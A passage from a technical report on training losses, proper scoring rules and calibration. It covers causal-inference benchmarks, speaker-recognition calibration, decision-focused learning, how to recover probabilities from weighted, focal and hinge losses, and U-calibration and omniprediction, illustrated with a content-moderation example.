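The tests used datasets with simulated outcomes, for which the true effect is known, because no one observes what would have happened to a treated person without treatment. In three small benchmarks, every propensity model was linear. One of them, Kang–Schafer, is a deliberately hard simulation in which the model receives only distorted versions of the variables that determine treatment, so a linear model is misspecified. Some propensities are also close to 0 or 1. The other two use background data from real studies, one of job training and one of home visits to infants (IHDP).

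The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated effect. It includes trimming, a common remedy that fits the propensity model with log loss and then discards people with extreme scores. The Hájek estimator rescales the weights so that they add up correctly, and the augmented estimator adds a separate model of the outcomes.

| Benchmark and estimator | Log loss | Log loss with trimming | Tailored rule |
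|---|---|---|---|
| Kang–Schafer, plain weighting | 66.90 | 6.54 | 2.68 |
| Kang–Schafer, Hájek | 8.12 | 8.10 | 1.95 |
| Kang–Schafer, augmented | 46.51 | 6.21 | 5.07 |
| Jobs, plain weighting | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Jobs, Hájek | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Jobs, augmented | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| IHDP, plain weighting | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| IHDP, Hájek | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| IHDP, augmented | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

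The tailored rule did best on the benchmark with a misspecified model and extreme propensities, as the theory predicts. The gap of 66.90 to 2.68 overstates its advantage in a typical run, because a few runs with very large errors dominate a squared error. The mean absolute errors were 12.21 and 2.13. Trimming alone removed most of the excess error under plain weighting. On the Jobs data, trimming beat the tailored rule with all three estimators.

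These results also don't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the output function. Replacing the sigmoid in a linear model changes which sets of probabilities the model can produce, and the new function makes extreme probabilities harder to reach. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding extreme probabilities, which clipping and trimming also do, but more crudely.

A larger test used 32 simulated scenarios built on 4,802 real cases with 58 variables each. Three estimators in each scenario gave 96 comparisons per model. Plaud and colleagues report that the tailored rule had lower error than log loss in 95 of them with a neural network and in 62 with XGBoost. But in their detailed results for the neural network, which are rounded to two decimals, log loss had lower error in nine comparisons and tied in a few more. The tailored rule's gains were larger in scenarios with many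 extreme propensities.

The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of loss. In one scenario, the tailored rule reduced the neural network's error under plain weighting from 1.73 to 1.58. XGBoost's error was 0.42 with ordinary log loss and 0.10 with the tailored rule. A developer who can use a better model may gain more from that than from a better loss, although combining the two gave the lowest error here.

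### Aiming calibration at one region

Speaker recognition is a nearly pure case of misspecification, because data are abundant and the model is very simple. A recogniser compares a recording with a known voice and produces a raw score. A calibration step converts the score into a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the target speaker is talking than if someone else is. The standard conversion multiplies the score by one constant and adds another.

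Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, fitted these two constants to about 120 million scores and tested the result on about 80 million trials from a 2012 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. The evaluation measured errors at two thresholds, likelihood ratios of about 100 and 1,000, which suit users for whom false alarms are very harmful.

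Practitioners already had a way to emphasise high thresholds when fitting. They minimise log loss as if target speakers were much rarer than they are in the data, then remove this artificial base rate from the log-odds so that the reweighting doesn't distort the result. When the artificial base rate is low, a probability of one half corresponds to a high likelihood ratio, so any weight the scoring rule puts near one half falls on the high thresholds.

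Log loss spreads its weight widely, so this shift focuses it only loosely on the known decision. On the log-odds scale, the Brier score puts more of its weight near a probability of one half. In the tests, the Brier score and an asymmetric rule both reached a lower cost than log loss and were less sensitive to the choice of artificial base rate. A rule with even more weight at the extremes than log loss did very badly because outlying scores had too much influence on it.

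The Brier fit was better calibrated at the tested thresholds but worse at lower ones, where the log-loss fit came closer to the ideal. A straight line couldn't fit well at every threshold, and the scoring rule determined where it fit badly. When Brümmer and Doddington replaced the line with a flexible increasing curve fitted to the same development data, it performed very similarly to the best tailored fits, without their having to choose which thresholds to favor. This is good evidence that the tailored rules were compensating for the line's rigidity.

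They caution that the advantage may not hold for small calibration datasets, other recognisers or other thresholds. They also expect that training a more complex model with a narrowly focused rule would increase the risk of overfitting, and think log loss helps protect against this because it covers a wide range of thresholds.

### Training through the decision

Many decisions are more complicated than acting when a probability exceeds a threshold. For example, a delivery company predicts travel times on hundreds of roads, and an optimisation program then uses them to choose a route. Decision-focused learning trains the prediction model on the cost of the decisions its predictions lead to. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial by Liu (2026), defines the loss for one case as the actual cost of the chosen decision minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight. This is a task-specific loss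 in this report's terms.

Liu illustrates the approach with a choice between two routes. One always costs 1, and the other's cost depends on travel conditions, summarised by a number x. A straight line fitted by least squares predicts the second route's cost well overall, but it crosses 1 near x = 4, while the best point to switch routes is near x = 1. A line that crosses in the right place leads to nearly optimal choices despite its worse overall fit, although, as with the two splits, the least-squares line is the better predictor for most other purposes.

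Minimising the decision loss directly is difficult. In a problem like route choice, a small change in the predictions usually leaves the chosen route the same, so the gradient of the loss is zero and doesn't indicate how to improve the predictions. When the route does change, the loss jumps. Researchers therefore usually train with a smoother substitute, such as the SPO+ loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas, which is convex.

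Another option is to learn the substitute loss from examples. Shah and colleagues' locally optimised decision losses require a program that can compute the decision loss any given prediction would produce for a training case. For each case, they fit a simple convex function to these computed losses, then train the prediction model on the fitted functions. A later version learns a single map from a case's features to the parameters of its loss, so that data from one case can help fit the loss for similar cases. In both versions, any error in the fitted loss carries over into the model's training objective.

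A perfectly accurate general-purpose prediction can still fail because it leaves out information the decision needs. If a shop pays 1 for each item it stocks and loses 4 for each sale it misses, it should stock up to the 75th percentile of demand. A forecast of average demand doesn't give that percentile, but a forecast of the full distribution does. This problem doesn't arise with a yes-or-no outcome, because a single probability describes the whole distribution.

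The decision can also guide which data to collect. In the route example, observations with x above 4 improve the fit but can't change the choice, so Liu recommends concentrating on values between 0 and 2. The tutorial applies this to human preference labels for AI systems, which are expensive. It suggests that developers collect them for prompts where plausible models would lead to different actions.

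### Why fitting the probabilities first can win

It may seem that training for the decision should never be worse than ignoring it. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove otherwise. They study decisions with a known cost that depends on an uncertain outcome, and compare three methods:

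- Estimate-then-optimize fits a probability model by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising log loss, and then chooses the cheapest decision according to that model.
- Integrated estimation-optimization uses the same class of models but chooses the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the training data.
- Sample average approximation uses no probability model and chooses the decision that would have cost least on the training data.

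The comparison uses regret, which is the expected cost of the chosen decision minus that of the best possible decision. When the model class contains the truth, the regret of all three methods falls to zero roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. In that case, fitting the model first (estimate-then-optimize) is the best method in large samples and using no model is the worst. The result covers the whole distribution of regret as well as its average, so the chance that regret exceeds any given amount is no higher with estimate-then-optimize than with the integrated method.

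The reason is that, close to the best decision, regret depends on the square of the error in the estimated parameters. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller error in large samples than maximum likelihood. The integrated method learns from the data only through the costs of decisions, so it discards some information about the parameters. This argument supports log loss in particular, since other strictly proper rules don't in general use the data as efficiently.

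When the model class doesn't contain the truth, the order reverses. With unlimited data, the model-free method's regret still falls to zero. The integrated method reaches the lowest regret that any model in the class can achieve. Estimate-then-optimize chooses the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its regret is at least as high as the integrated method's. In the example with three kinds of message, minimising log loss leads to Split A however many messages the developer collects, and the blocking team keeps losing 100 units per 1,000.

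The theorem assumes a smooth problem with a single best setting of the parameters. Large neural networks don't have a single best setting, since many settings produce the same predictions. The model-free method has no direct counterpart when the decision must depend on each case's features, as it does in moderation.

### How wrong does the model have to be?

Taken literally, the 2023 theorem implies that the ranking reverses as soon as the model is wrong by any amount. This is little help in practice, because every model is somewhat wrong. Two later papers examine the cases between a correct model and a badly wrong one.

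Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) derive finite-sample results in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They measure misspecification partly by how much worse the decisions from the best log-loss fit would be than those from the best model in the class, given unlimited data. When this gap is large, the integrated method is less likely than fitting first to produce high regret, but fitting first can be safer when the model is nearly right.

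Whether a model is "nearly right" depends on the amount of data. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's error with sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Fitting first has the lowest regret if the model's error is much smaller than the noise, and the highest if it is much larger. When the two are similar in size, no method is always best. Fitting first then has the most bias but varies least from sample to sample, the model-free method has the least bias but varies most, and the integrated method is in between on both.

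Collecting more data can strengthen the case for a task-specific loss. Going from 10,000 observations to a million makes the sampling noise ten times smaller but does not correct the error from a model that is too simple. That error may be negligible beside the noise in the smaller dataset but dominate in the larger one. Developers may avoid this by using the extra data to train a more flexible model.

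The effect of a model's error on a decision depends on the kind of error as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that some errors have almost no effect on the decision, and they give conditions for recognising them. A model may therefore fail a statistical test of fit and still be adequate for a particular use. A model that fits well overall may also be wrong where the decision depends on its accuracy, like the least-squares line in the route example.

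### When the decision changes after training

These theorems use the same cost function for training and evaluation, so they don't show what happens when a predictor is reused. The experiments give some indirect evidence. In speaker recognition, the fit that was better at high thresholds was worse at low ones. In the breast cancer comparison by Flores and colleagues, the model trained for a 2% threshold lost its lead once the evaluation covered a much wider range of thresholds.

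A tailored rule can lose its advantage even when its predictions are reused in a closely related calculation. In the causal benchmarks, three different estimators use the same propensity scores. On the IHDP data, the tailored rule reduced the error only with plain weighting, and log loss did better with the other two estimators. Plaud and colleagues prove that their bound has the same form for all three, which implies that the tailored rule should suit each of them. But the other two estimators already limit the damage from extreme weights, which may leave less for a tailored rule to correct.

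A change in costs can do the same. Suppose the blocking team adopted Split B when a wrong removal had a cost of 9 and a miss had a cost of 1. The platform then introduces a quick appeals process, which reduces the cost of a wrong removal to 1 and so lowers the threshold to 0.5. The total cost with Split B is now 270 per 1,000 messages, because the team leaves alone the 400 messages with a probability of 0.6. Training with log loss would have produced Split A, with a total cost of 190.

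## What does a task-specific loss leave for later users?

When costs change after training, the platform still has the old classifier's scores, and the training loss determines whether it can convert them back into probabilities. For each true probability p, some score gives the lowest expected loss, and training pushes the predictor towards that score. A formula can recover p from the score if each value of p has a different best score, but not if a range of values shares the same one.

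| Training loss | Best score at p = 0.05 | Best score at p = 0.51 | Best score at p = 0.99 | What a later user can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.99 | p |
| Log loss, harmful messages weighted by 10 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.999 | p, given the weight |
| Exponential loss | −1.47 | 0.02 | 2.30 | p, given the link function |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.504 | 0.85 | p, given γ |
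| Hinge loss | −1 | 1 | 1 | whether p is above 0.5 |
| Cost-weighted error at 0.9 | anything below 0.9 | anything below 0.9 | 0.9 or more | whether p is above 0.9 |

### Class weights and resampling

When harmful messages are rare, developers often make each one count for more in training. If they multiply the log loss on harmful messages by w, the expected loss for a message becomes

−wp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

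Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best score, and solving for p gives the correction:

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

The weight multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by w, and the correction divides them by w. The same formulas hold for the Brier score and every other strictly proper rule, because the weighted expected loss is, up to a constant factor, the ordinary expected loss for a message whose probability is wp/(wp + 1 − p). Predicting that probability therefore minimises the weighted expected loss.

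With w = 10, a blocking team that treated the scores as probabilities would block every message with a true probability above 0.47. At a true probability of 0.5, the team's average loss is 4.5 if it blocks the message and 0.5 if it doesn't. The team can correct the scores, or keep them and raise its threshold from 0.9 to 0.989. With the uncorrected scores, the review team's threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.53.

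Rounding can spoil the correction because the weight maps high probabilities to a narrow range of scores. If the platform stores scores to two decimals, a score of 0.99 covers true probabilities from about 0.87 to 0.95, and the blocking team's threshold lies inside that range.

Resampling has the same effect as weighting. Discarding nine in ten harmless messages at random multiplies the odds of harm in the training data by 10, and also giving harmful messages a weight of 10 brings the factor to 100. *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) describes weighted losses and resampling as widely used when classes differ in size or in how much their errors matter. It also lists SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rare class. The correction is not exact for SMOTE, because the synthetic examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how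 common it is.

### A score needs its link function

Some models output an unrestricted number v, or raw score, rather than a probability. A link function maps probabilities to raw scores, and its inverse converts the scores to probabilities. A composite loss applies a loss on probabilities, such as log loss, to the converted score.

Suppose a developer starts with a loss on raw scores, L₁(v) for a harmful message and L₀(v) for a harmless one. At the best score, the derivative of p·L₁(v) + (1 − p)·L₀(v) is zero, so

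p = L₀′(v) / (L₀′(v) − L₁′(v)).

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, prove that this is the only conversion that makes the composite loss proper, except possibly where the loss is flat. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) gives a matching condition that does not need derivatives. The link must assign to each p a score that minimises the expected loss at p.

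Boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers, often uses the exponential loss, which is e^(−v) for a positive case and e^v for a negative one. The formula then gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), which differs from the usual sigmoid only by the factor of 2. A message with a true probability of 0.95 has a best score of 1.47, which the usual sigmoid converts to 0.81, so the blocking team would leave up a message it should remove. The mismatch is much larger for the tailored rule of Plaud and colleagues, whose output function approaches 0 and 1 far more slowly than the sigmoid.

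Nothing in the raw scores shows which link they need, so the developer has to store the link with the model.

### Losses that keep only one side of a threshold

Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, train with the hinge loss. With labels y = 1 for harmful and y = −1 for harmless, the loss is 1 − yv or zero, whichever is larger. For scores between −1 and 1, its expected value is

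p(1 − v) + (1 − p)(1 + v) = 1 + v(1 − 2p).

This is a straight line in v between −1 and 1, so it is lowest at v = 1 if p is above one half and at v = −1 if p is below. Scores outside that range do no better. Messages with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore have the same best score, and no transformation of the score can separate them, as Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*.

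Reid and Williamson also examine smooth approximations to the hinge loss. Each has a valid link, so p can in principle be recovered from the score. But in one fairly close approximation, the best scores for p = 0.51 and p = 0.99 are about 0.97 and 1.05, and a small error in the score would erase the difference. The gap narrows as the approximation gets closer to the hinge loss.

In practice, support vector machines give varied scores, because a limited model cannot put every case at exactly 1 or −1. Higher scores often go with higher probabilities, but the hinge loss doesn't guarantee this. A later user who wants probabilities needs new labelled cases to learn how the scores relate to them.

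A cost-weighted error at one threshold, such as the blocking team's loss, has the same defect at a different threshold. Reid and Williamson prove that such a loss guarantees correct decisions only at the threshold used in training, and that a loss on probabilities guarantees them at every threshold only if it is strictly proper. A developer could avoid this by training several classifiers at different thresholds. Nine ideal classifiers, at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, would locate p to within 0.1.

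### Focal loss

Focal loss lies between these cases because it distorts probabilities but doesn't merge them. Researchers introduced it in 2017 for object detection in images, where one class greatly outnumbers the others. It multiplies log loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct class, so training concentrates on the hard cases. With γ = 2, the usual setting, the factor is 0.25 for a case the model is unsure about (q = 0.5) and 0.01 for one it gets confidently right (q = 0.9).

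In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) give an example in which the same combination of features occurs 100 times in the training data, 80 times with a positive label. Any strictly proper loss is minimized by a prediction of 0.8, but focal loss with γ = 2 is minimized by a prediction between 0.62 and 0.63. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. They also prove that with two classes, the prediction that minimizes it is always closer to 0.5 than the true probability is, except where the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

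They also derive a closed formula for recovering the true probabilities. It depends on how steeply the loss falls as the probability t given to the correct class rises:

s(t) = (1 − t)^γ / t − γ(1 − t)^(γ − 1) log t.

With two classes and a score of q for the positive class, the true probability is

p = s(1 − q) / (s(q) + s(1 − q)).

The formula never changes which class scores higher, so a user who only wants the likelier class can ignore it. The blocking team needs the formula because, if it applied its threshold of 0.9 directly to the focal scores, it would block only messages with a true probability above 0.997. The right threshold on those scores is about 0.69.

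Komisarenko and Kull interpret the formula as the first of two steps in computing focal loss. The formula is a fixed map that makes predictions more confident, and a proper loss then scores the mapped predictions. Training is identical under either description, so the developer has in effect trained the network with a proper loss and one extra output layer, then removed that layer before releasing the model. A later user who knows γ can put the layer back.

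The map approximately multiplies the log-odds of the score by a constant. For γ = 2 the constant is about 2.7, and Komisarenko and Kull prove that the exact factor always lies between 2.45 and 3. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, also multiplies log-odds by a constant, which it chooses using labelled data.

Komisarenko proves that the same split exists for any loss that depends only on the probability given to the correct class, provided that the loss is convex, becomes infinitely steep as this probability approaches zero, and is still falling when the probability reaches one. Absolute error fails the second condition because its slope is constant, which is consistent with its tendency to produce only zeros and ones.

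### When the formula makes calibration worse

All these formulas assume that training has found the best score for every case. Charoenphakdee and colleagues first tested the focal formula on simulated data with known probabilities, where it reduced the calibration error almost to zero. It also reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on SVHN, a large set of labelled photographs of house numbers, but increased the error for the same type of network on CIFAR10, a smaller set of labelled photographs. The formula helped less when they used a more complex network or cut the training data to a tenth.

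A large network may fit its training labels too closely, which would make it overconfident on new images. Focal loss makes predictions less confident, so the two errors would partly cancel. Applying a formula that corrects for focal loss's underconfidence would then leave the overconfidence.

Komisarenko's results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 types of object, fit this account. Without correction, networks trained with log loss had a calibration error of 17.3%, and those trained with focal loss at γ = 2 had 9.8%. He also trained networks with seven different losses and used held-out data to choose a correction map for each. Focal loss was the only one whose chosen map matched the theoretical one. Log loss should need no map in theory, but using one worked better on the held-out data.

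A later user should check a formula against labelled cases before relying on it. The formula is most trustworthy when the training set was large relative to the model.

### Detail that no formula restores

Even an exact correction can't recover distinctions that the model never learned. In the earlier example of a model that can form only two groups, suppose the developer minimises the Brier score but counts each harmless message nine times, to reflect the blocking team's costs. Training produces Split B, which separates only the most dangerous kind of message from the rest, with scores of 0.05 and 0.68 for the two groups.

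The correction, with w = 1/9, turns these scores into 0.325 and 0.95, which are the observed frequencies in the two groups. The classifier is now calibrated, but 800 messages still share the same score, and the review team has to read them all. The team's cost is 550 per 1,000 messages. The unweighted Brier score would have led to Split A and a cost of 350. The correction restored calibration, but only retraining could reverse the weights' effect on refinement. A model that can't match the frequency in each group, such as a straight line, might not even be calibrated after the correction.

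A narrowly focused loss doesn't always harm other users. Komisarenko trained classifiers on nine two-class image datasets with a strictly proper rule that puts almost all its weight on thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. He compared them with classifiers trained in three other ways, and applied temperature scaling to all four. The focused rule had an average rank of 1.67 on log loss, compared with 3.39 for training with log loss itself. He had picked this rule from 63 candidates because it did well across many assumptions about how bad each kind of error is, so the comparison favours it somewhat. Its advantage was also least reliable when one error was much worse than the other, where the rule puts the least weight.

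### What the developer needs to record

A later user can apply these corrections only if the developer has recorded how the scores were produced, starting with the loss and its settings, such as γ. From the loss, the user can also tell whether a correction exists. After training with hinge loss, the user can get probabilities only by collecting new labels.

The record should also include the class weights and the share of each class that the developer kept or duplicated when sampling. The user needs both to divide the odds by their combined effect. A user who knows about a weight of 10 but not about tenfold sampling would correct a score of 0.84 to 0.34, when the true probability is 0.05.

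The last item is the link function, with a note on whether the published score is the raw number, the converted number or a fully corrected probability. Without that note, a careful user might repeat a correction the developer has already made. With a weight of 10, correcting twice turns a true probability of 0.05 into 0.005. A message with a true probability of 0.5 would score 0.09, so the review team would skip it.

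## Can one predictor serve users whose costs are unknown?

A developer who doesn't know how much errors will harm later users can still aim for a predictor that leaves none of them worse off. A good average score doesn't guarantee this. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts that beat a constant forecast on the Brier score but lose money for some of the people who follow them.

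### Better on average, worse for some

In their example, an event happens in half of all rounds. The forecaster announces 0 or 1 in each round and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happens. Its Brier score is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, so it averages 0.20. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 in every round.

A user with a threshold of 0.1 bets in every round. A bet on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet against the event loses 0.9 if it happens and wins 0.1 if it doesn't.

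| | Share of rounds | Payoff from following the forecasts | Payoff from following the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event, forecast 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Event, forecast 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| No event, forecast 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| No event, forecast 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average per round | | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The user bets against the event whenever the forecast is 0, but the event happens in 20% of those rounds, often enough that betting on it would be better. A user who follows the constant forecast bets on the event every time and earns more.

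Users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 gain from the forecasts, while those outside that range lose. The Brier score averages over all thresholds, and here the gains outweigh the losses.

Replacing every 0 with 0.2 and every 1 with 0.8 removes the loss. The user with a threshold of 0.1 now bets on the event in every round and earns 0.4, and users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 make the same decisions as before. The Brier score also improves to 0.16. The original forecasts separated likely rounds from unlikely ones, but they were too extreme.

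Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring rule can fail in this way. For any such rule, they take a forecaster who announces only 0 or 1 and set the error rate so that the forecaster scores the same as the constant forecast. They then construct another rule, with its weight closer to the extreme thresholds, under which the constant forecast scores clearly better.

Log loss has no upper bound, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but a less extreme version of the same forecaster leads to the same problem. Suppose the forecasts are 0.01 and 0.99 and fall on the correct side of 0.5 86% of the time. Their log loss is 0.65, against 0.69 for a constant forecast of 0.5. Yet the user with a threshold of 0.1 earns 0.36 by following them, less than the 0.4 from following the constant forecast.

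### What calibration guarantees to every user

The relabelled forecasts are calibrated, and calibration limits every user's regret. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no user's regret against the constant forecast exceeds four times the calibration error. Their proof groups rounds by forecast. If the event happens with frequency q in the rounds with forecast p, a user who acts on p instead of q loses at most 4|p − q| per round. This is consistent with the factor of two that Gopalan and Hu found for payoffs between 0 and 1, a range half as wide. In the betting example, the 0-or-1 forecasts have a calibration error of 0.2 per round, so the bound on regret is 0.8, while the user's actual regret is 0.1.

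Forecasts can also be badly calibrated without causing this kind of harm. Suppose the event happens in every round of the first half and in none of the second, and the forecaster always forecasts the share of past rounds in which it happened. The forecast stays at 1 for the first half and then falls slowly to 0.5. Every forecast in the second half is much too high, so the calibration error averages about 0.35 per round. But in the long run, every user does exactly as well as with a constant forecast of 0.5.

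For example, a user with a threshold of 0.8 acts needlessly for the first quarter of the second half, until the forecast drops below 0.8. With the constant forecast, the same user would never act and would miss every event in the first half, at the same total cost.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement than calibration. The U-calibration error of a sequence of forecasts is its largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule, compared with always forecasting the event's overall frequency. Each user's loss is a proper scoring rule, so a low U-calibration error means low regret for every user, whatever their costs. An evaluator can estimate this error by checking only users whose decisions depend on a single threshold, because the largest regret among them is between half the U-calibration error and the full error.

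### The price of calibration in sequential forecasting

U-calibration is also easier to achieve than calibration when outcomes arrive one at a time and may follow any pattern. Theorists model this setting as a game of T rounds in which an adversary chooses each outcome knowing the forecaster's method and past forecasts, but not the current forecast.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a simple method with a total U-calibration error of order √T over T rounds. It draws each forecast at random from a distribution around the average of past outcomes, which narrows as the rounds accumulate. They choose the distribution's shape so that a user with any threshold acts with the same probability as under Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, run on that user's own payoffs. Each user therefore does about as well as they would with a learning algorithm built for them alone. The forecasts must be random because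 an adversary who could predict each one would set the outcome to 0 whenever the forecast was at least 0.5 and to 1 otherwise, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 would always be wrong.

Calibration error cannot shrink this fast. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) credits the best known lower bound to Dagan and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that the total error must grow at least like T^0.54389. They were also the first to improve the classical upper bound of T^(2/3), which dates from 1998, but they didn't specify by how much. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) then gave a computationally efficient way to achieve such an improvement. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, give the first explicit exponent below 2/3.

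| Total error | Growth with T | At T = 1,000,000, without constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration, achievable | √T | 1,000 |
| Calibration, lower bound | T^0.54389 | 1,800 |
| Calibration, best explicit upper bound | T^0.662942288 | 9,500 |
| Calibration, classical upper bound | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The recent upper bounds answer a theoretical question but would make little practical difference, even over a million rounds. The true rate for calibration is somewhere between the rates in the second and third rows.

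With K possible outcomes instead of two, the method of Kleinberg and colleagues has an error of order K√T over T forecasts. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (Luo et al., 2024) shows that the best possible rate is √(KT). The error grows only like log T if every user's loss changes smoothly with the forecast, but this condition excludes users with a threshold, whose loss jumps when the forecast crosses it.

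U-calibration has a faster rate than calibration but guarantees less. It compares a user's results with those of one fixed action, whereas calibration also guarantees that the user could not have gained by systematically reinterpreting the forecasts. In the example with the falling forecasts, someone who treated every forecast below 1 as a 0 would have made hardly any mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any sequence of badly calibrated forecasts, some user would have gained substantially from such a reinterpretation. They doubt that calibration adds much for weather forecasts, but suggest insisting on it when the outcome depends on someone who cares about the user's action, such as an opponent in a game. Moderation is closer to the game, because people who write messages to evade a moderation system care about what it does.

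### Competing with a whole class of models

A constant forecast is a low standard for a classifier that reads each message. Omniprediction instead requires that, for each user, the predictor do almost as well as whichever model in a given class suits them best.

*Omnipredictors* defines the idea for a family of losses and a class of models C. Write x for a case, such as a message, and y for its outcome. A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the family,

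average of ℓ(k(p(x)), y) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(c(x), y) over all c in C, plus ε.

Here ε is a small tolerance, and k is a transformation, determined by the loss, that maps a score to the action that would have the lowest expected loss if the score were the true probability. For squared error, k(p) is p. For a team with a decision threshold, k(p) is to act exactly when p is at or above the threshold. For the exponential loss used in boosting, k(p) is ½ log(p/(1 − p)), the link function from the previous section. A user who knows the loss can compute k without any data.

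In the earlier example with three kinds of message, a model limited to two groups will serve either the blocking team poorly with Split A or the review team poorly with Split B.

| Predictor | Blocking team's cost | Review team's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split A | 450 | 350 |
| Split B | 350 | 550 |
| Three scores: 0.05, 0.6 and 0.95 | 350 | 350 |

The predictor with three scores does as well as the better split for each team. It is an omnipredictor for the class of two-group models but isn't in that class, because it uses three groups. Omniprediction therefore avoids the trade-off between users by allowing the predictor to be more complex than the models it is compared with.

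The extra complexity can be unavoidable. In an example from *Omnipredictors*, each case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user with a threshold of one half should act when x₁ > x₂, and one with a threshold of three quarters should act when x₁ > 3x₂. The best dividing line rotates as the costs change, so a linear classifier trained for one set of costs is wrong for another. Recalibrating its scores doesn't help, because the two users need linear scores that rank the cases differently.

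### From subgroups to losses

The original construction of omnipredictors uses multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 to protect subpopulations from unfair predictions. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within each of many subgroups, which may overlap. Split A is calibrated overall but not multicalibrated, because among the messages it scores at 0.72, the most dangerous kind is harmful 95% of the time and the rest 60%.

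*Omnipredictors* extends the definition from subgroups to models that output any number. The extended definition requires that, among cases with the same score, no model in C is correlated with the outcome. This is enough for omniprediction if the losses are convex.

Among the cases with a score of s, a fraction s are positive. Any competing model c from the class is uncorrelated with the outcome in this group, so its average output is the same for the positive cases as for the negative ones. For a convex loss, replacing c's outputs with that average cannot increase the average loss on either set of cases, so c does no better than a single action applied to the whole group. The best single action is k(s), which the user of the multicalibrated predictor already takes. Summing over the groups shows that this user does at least as well as c overall.

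The step that replaces varied outputs with their average fails if the loss isn't convex, and *Omnipredictors* gives counterexamples for such losses. The paper also shows that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to rules that apply a threshold to a model in the class. Someone who wants to compete with every rule of the form "act if this linear score exceeds 2" has to include those rules in C, not just the linear scores.

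To build a multicalibrated predictor, the developer starts with a crude one and searches, among cases with similar scores, for a model in C that still predicts the outcome. If there is one, the developer uses it to divide the cases further and searches again. The procedure is a form of boosting because the search method can be weak. If some model in C labels 70% of cases correctly, the method only has to find one that does slightly better than chance, say 51%.

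### Calibration on one side of a threshold

Multicalibration is a stronger condition than omniprediction requires. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) builds on a 2023 result by Gopalan and others that uses two simpler conditions and an imaginary set of outcomes.

Suppose we keep the real messages but draw each outcome at random from the predictor's own probability. In this simulated world the scores are the true probabilities, so a user who applies k makes the best possible decisions. The same decisions are nearly the best available in the real world if two kinds of average loss barely change between the worlds:

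- The loss from the user's own decisions stays about the same if the predictor is calibrated.
- The loss from each competing model stays about the same if the predictor is multiaccurate, meaning that its errors, y − p(x), are uncorrelated with a set of functions derived from the models and losses.

Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve than multicalibration because it applies to all cases together, not to each score separately. Full calibration was still hard to achieve, and the procedure that combined it with multiaccuracy needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε¹⁰.

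Okoroafor and colleagues replace full calibration with a weaker condition, which they call proper calibration and other authors call step calibration. For every cut-off v, the total error among cases with scores up to v must be small:

|average of (y − p(x)) × [1 if p(x) ≤ v, otherwise 0]| ≤ ε.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 different scores, each to 1% of messages, and the observed frequency is alternately 0.1 above and 0.1 below the score. The ECE is 0.1, but the errors of neighbouring scores cancel, so their total below any threshold, weighted by share of messages, is at most 0.001. A user with a threshold needs to know only how many mistakes to expect above and below it, and the scores predict both numbers almost exactly. Other users' losses are weighted averages over thresholds, so small total errors are enough for them too.

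Step calibration protects the user from fewer mistakes than full calibration does. If the threshold is 0.35 and the messages scored at 0.30 are harmful 40% of the time, the user makes the wrong decision on those messages. Full calibration would prevent this mistake, whereas step calibration prevents only mistakes that a model in the class would have avoided.

### How many examples does it take?

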